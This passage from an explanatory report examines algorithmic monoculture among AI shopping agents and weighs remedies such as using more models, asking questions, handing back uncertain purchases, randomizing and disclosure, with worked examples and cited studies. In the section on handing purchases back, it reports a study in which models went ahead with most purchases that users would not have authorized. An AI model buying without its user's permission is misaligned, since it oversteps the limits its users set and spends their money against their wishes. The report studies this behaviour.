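### Why buyers converge

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that everyone can sensibly choose the same algorithm and still end up worse off. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

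The same thing can happen to two people shopping for second-hand bikes. Suppose three bikes are for sale. Two are equally good, and the third has a cracked frame that is hard to spot. A buyer's own ranking, which is independent of the other buyer's, puts the cracked bike first 20 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 60 per cent. A shared AI agent puts it first only 5 per cent of the time, second 40 per cent and last 55 per cent. Your chance of getting the cracked bike is then:

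| | The other buyer ranks the bikes alone | The other buyer uses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| You rank the bikes yourself | 22.0% | 24.3% |
| You use the agent | 12.5% | 22.5% |

You are better off using the agent whatever the other buyer does. But if you both use it, you both do slightly worse than if neither did. Whoever buys second gets the next bike on the same list, which is the cracked one 40 per cent of the time. If both buyers had ranked the bikes themselves, the second buyer's independent ranking would have cut that risk to 24 per cent.

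The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are small too. In one example with three candidates, the firms do about 4 per cent worse with the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. With the error distribution behind the logit model, there is no loss.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that firms choosing freely get at least half of the best possible total value. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) The proof requires, roughly, that every ranking be more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If rankings violate this condition badly enough, the loss has no limit. An agent that reliably prefers the worse of two products violates the condition, so the guarantee may not hold when agents share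 a bias.

The hiring result depends on only one firm being able to hire each candidate. It therefore applies to second-hand bikes, holiday cottages and concert seats, but not to headphones, because a factory can make another pair. The incentive to use the same agent does apply to headphones, because people choose an agent for what it buys them, not for the information their orders give producers. They may therefore all pick the most accurate one, even if its remaining errors distort demand.

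### What each remedy can change

A remedy can reduce the shared bias, the error correlation or the delegated share:

| Remedy | What it reduces | Cost to the buyer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More models | Correlation, and bias if the models' biases differ | Some people use a less accurate model | Quiz markets and a simulated freight market |
| Separate training runs | Correlation | Less accurate models, unless the developer collects more data | Mathematical proofs |
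| More questions | Shared bias | Time and patience | Tests with simulated users |
| Handing back uncertain purchases | Delegated share, and bias if the agent knows when it is guessing | Time | Tests with people playing the customer |
| Random choice between similar products | Shared bias and correlation | More wrong purchases | Tests of whether models can randomize |
| Gradual updates | Sudden changes in bias | Waiting for improvements | A worked example |
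| Disclosing the model behind each order | Nothing directly | Sellers may target the model | A proposal and a worked example |

### More models

Suppose *m* models each place an equal share of the orders. Two orders picked at random come from the same model with a probability of 1/m. With a very large number of buyers, the average error correlation is therefore:

ρ = ρ_across + (ρ_within − ρ_across)/m

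Here ρ_within is the correlation between two copies of one model, and ρ_across is the correlation between two different models. If the models' shares are unequal, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index replaces 1/m. The table uses ρ_within = 0.68 and ρ_across = 0.40, which Begin and colleagues measured on quiz questions. It assumes the earlier market with a correct price of $30, full delegation and individual errors with a standard deviation of 10 units.

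| Number of models | Error correlation | Effective number of independent buyers | Standard deviation of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.5 | $2.75 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.9 | $2.45 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 2.2 | $2.25 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 2.3 | $2.18 |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 2.5 | $2.11 |

Going from one model to five reduces the typical price error by 18 per cent. People could achieve the same reduction by making 18 per cent of their purchases themselves, as long as their mistakes were independent and averaged zero. Even an unlimited number of models would reduce the error only as much as people making 23 per cent of their purchases themselves.

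Another test suggests that the 0.40 isn't peculiar to quizzes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models estimate unfamiliar quantities. It removed a shared tendency to compress large and small numbers, and found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between different models' errors. These figures exclude random variation between runs of the same model. Dividing 0.40 by 0.68 removes that variation from the quiz results too and gives 0.59, so the two studies roughly agree. Letting the models debate reduced disagreement within a team by 93 per cent but reduced their shared error by only about 1 per cent.

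In the simulated freight market described earlier, Ezaki and colleagues divided the shippers among GPT, Claude and Gemini. The three most popular carriers received 41 per cent of first choices, compared with 46 per cent when every shipper used GPT. The mixed market was run only five times, so that difference could be due to chance. All three models favored the same carrier on the first day, but their choices later diverged. The top three carriers' share was 51 per cent with Gemini alone but never rose above 31 per cent with Claude alone. Mixing the models gave roughly the average of their separate results, so switching every shipper to Claude would have spread demand more than mixing did.

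Models also seem to have trouble making different choices on purpose. Ezaki and colleagues cite experiments from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) in which language models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by diverging, while people in the same games learned to diverge.

The benefit of using several models depends heavily on how correlated they are. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) simulated spreading farm advice across several models, with a cap on how much any user could lose as a result. Spreading the advice reduced total losses by 1 to 16 per cent, depending on the crop, when the models' common errors had a correlation of 0.5, but the gain disappeared at correlations of 0.95 or above.

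*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that a single system can match or beat many separate ones if it combines their information. In its simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, averaging all the firms' estimates worked slightly better than letting each firm use its own, and both beat a single shared estimate. A shopping agent that combined estimates could similarly make smaller errors in how many units it buys for each user.

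But those candidates each had a single true quality. When tastes differ, combining models can move sales further from what buyers want. Suppose half of all buyers want headphones A, but three models each have a 60 per cent chance of picking A for any buyer. If we divide buyers among the models, A gets 60 per cent of sales. If the three models vote on every purchase, A gets 65 per cent.

### What separate training can do

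A developer could train several models on the same data and give different users different ones. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied how often all the models in such a group would be wrong about the same yes-or-no question. Such a shared error would be like every agent leaving a manufacturer's product off the shortlist.

Training models separately works well against errors caused by randomness in training. If each run has an independent 20 per cent chance of misjudging a kettle, all five of five runs will misjudge it only about 3 times in 10,000.

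Using five models doesn't help if the data lack the relevant cases. Suppose one buyer in 1,000 needs headphones that fit over a hearing aid, and the developer has data on 1,000 buyers. There is a 37 per cent chance that the data include no such buyer, in which case all five models are likely to fail that group. With three times as much data, the chance falls to 5 per cent, and with five times as much, to 0.7 per cent. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid the need for more data.

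They also give a condition under which repeated training on one data set does help. Let q be the chance that a single run is wrong about a case, and let r be the chance that replacing the training data changes the answer when the random settings stay the same. If q is below a half, then with a probability of at least 1 − √r, the data are good enough that the chance of all k models being wrong is no more than:

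(2q + √r)^k

With q = 0.1, r = 0.01 and five models, that is 0.24 per cent. However, making training this stable requires a lot of data. If the developer needs only a few models, training each one on a separate part of the data is usually more efficient. Each model then learns from fewer examples, so its users may get a less accurate agent.

### More questions

Asking users what they want addresses shared bias more directly, because every answer replaces a default. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, tested this with simulated users who left out details, changed their minds and had limited patience:

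| | Never asks | Asks simple questions | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping tasks completed | 52.5% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Retail customer service tasks completed | 49.9% | 67.6% | 71.6% |

The gain in shopping was small, and one of the seven published questioning methods did worse than not asking. No method got the simulated shoppers to reveal even half of what they had left unsaid.

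Some people can't answer because they haven't formed a preference yet. In a study of shopping for sweaters, *Beyond expert users* (2026) asked people about ten features, such as the neckline. When they had no settled preference about a feature, it showed them some material and asked again, letting them say that they didn't care. This seems a sensible way to help an undecided shopper, but if one agent shows the same pictures to a million undecided people, it may give many of them the same preference. It would then be hard to say whether the resulting sales were an error.

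### Handing uncertain purchases back

An agent that returns some decisions to its user reduces the delegated share, but the effect on sales depends on which decisions it returns. In the headphone example, the agent knows four of a buyer's five preferences and assumes that the fifth favors A. The four known preferences are split evenly between A and B for 37.5 per cent of buyers. The agent buys A for all of them, although half want B, so A gets 69 per cent of sales. If the agent let those buyers choose for themselves, A's share would fall back to 50 per cent. If it returned the same number of purchases at random, A would still have 62 per cent.

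An agent will ask the user to break a tie only if it detects that it is guessing. If it treats its default as a fact about the user, it will find no tie and won't ask.

*Preference Is Not Permission* gives reason to worry that using more models would not restore the signal. When the researchers told 16 models that a product was a poor match for the user's taste, the models still made 89 per cent of the purchases. People playing the customer would have allowed an automatic purchase in only 29 per cent of those cases.

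The researchers then added a second model that checked whether the product information settled the user's stated concern. It stopped every purchase that the first model would have made on missing or conflicting evidence, and it asked for confirmation 181 times, compared with 657 if the agents had always asked. But it didn't check taste, so it would do little about a shared bias in fit. Giving each model a short list of rules based on a person's own decisions reduced unauthorized purchases by 35 percentage points on average, but the models then missed 36 per cent of the purchases that people would have been happy to leave to them, up from 15 per cent.

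People can approve a purchase without choosing among the alternatives. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were better at avoiding manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But one participant accepted the trash bags the agent picked and realized only later that they might be too small, and another never saw the alternatives. A third asked for the top three products instead of a finished decision. That would give users a choice, although a shared shortlist can still exclude the product they would have liked best.

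### Choosing at random

If an agent can't tell which of two products a user would prefer, it could choose at random instead of always buying the same one. Suppose 80 per cent of such users want headphones A and the rest want B:

| What the agent does | A's share of sales | Buyers who get the wrong pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always buys A | 100% | 20% |
| Buys A 80 per cent of the time | 80% | 32% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

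The second rule makes sales match what people want, but 12 more buyers in every 100 get the wrong pair of headphones. Few people would knowingly choose an agent that did this for the benefit of manufacturers. Users would accept random purchases as easily as random delays for car chargers only if they cared little about which pair they got. If the wrong pair were worth $1 less to a buyer than the right one, the second rule would cost the average user 12 cents.

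The agent would also need to know that the right figure is 80 per cent, which it could perhaps learn from purchases that people made themselves. It would need a source of randomness outside the model, too. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that models told to randomize still tended to make similar choices when they saw the same input, but closely followed random numbers supplied to them.

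An agent that occasionally buys a less familiar product at random may still help future buyers, because the purchase gives the product a chance to earn reviews. Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it may explore too little. If a hiring platform stops showing a candidate after a few recruiters scroll past, for example, recruiters may never learn that the candidate is good.

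### Gradual updates and disclosure

Suppose a new version of a model would reduce headphones A's share by 8 percentage points among the model's users. If the developer updates everyone on the same day, A's maker loses those sales before anyone can check whether the new version is better. If the developer instead updates a random tenth of users each week, the share falls by 0.8 points a week. After the first week, the developer can compare returns and overrides between updated and non-updated users, and stop the update if the new version serves people worse. But some users wait up to ten weeks for any improvement, and the new version's full bias still affects the market once everyone has it.

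Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets consider disclosing which models trade on them, but don't test this. In a shop, disclosure wouldn't correct the agent's errors, but it could stop producers from misreading them. If the maker of headphones B knew that it had 50 per cent of sales to people who choose for themselves but only 40 per cent of sales through one model, it would have a reason to investigate before cutting production. The comparison wouldn't prove that the model was making errors, because the two groups of customers may have different tastes.

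Disclosure could also help sellers tailor their listings to a particular model, which is a reason to publish totals instead of labeling each order for the seller. Disclosure also becomes less useful as people delegate more. If agents placed every order, B's maker would have no human purchases to compare with, unless the agents regularly handed some back to people.
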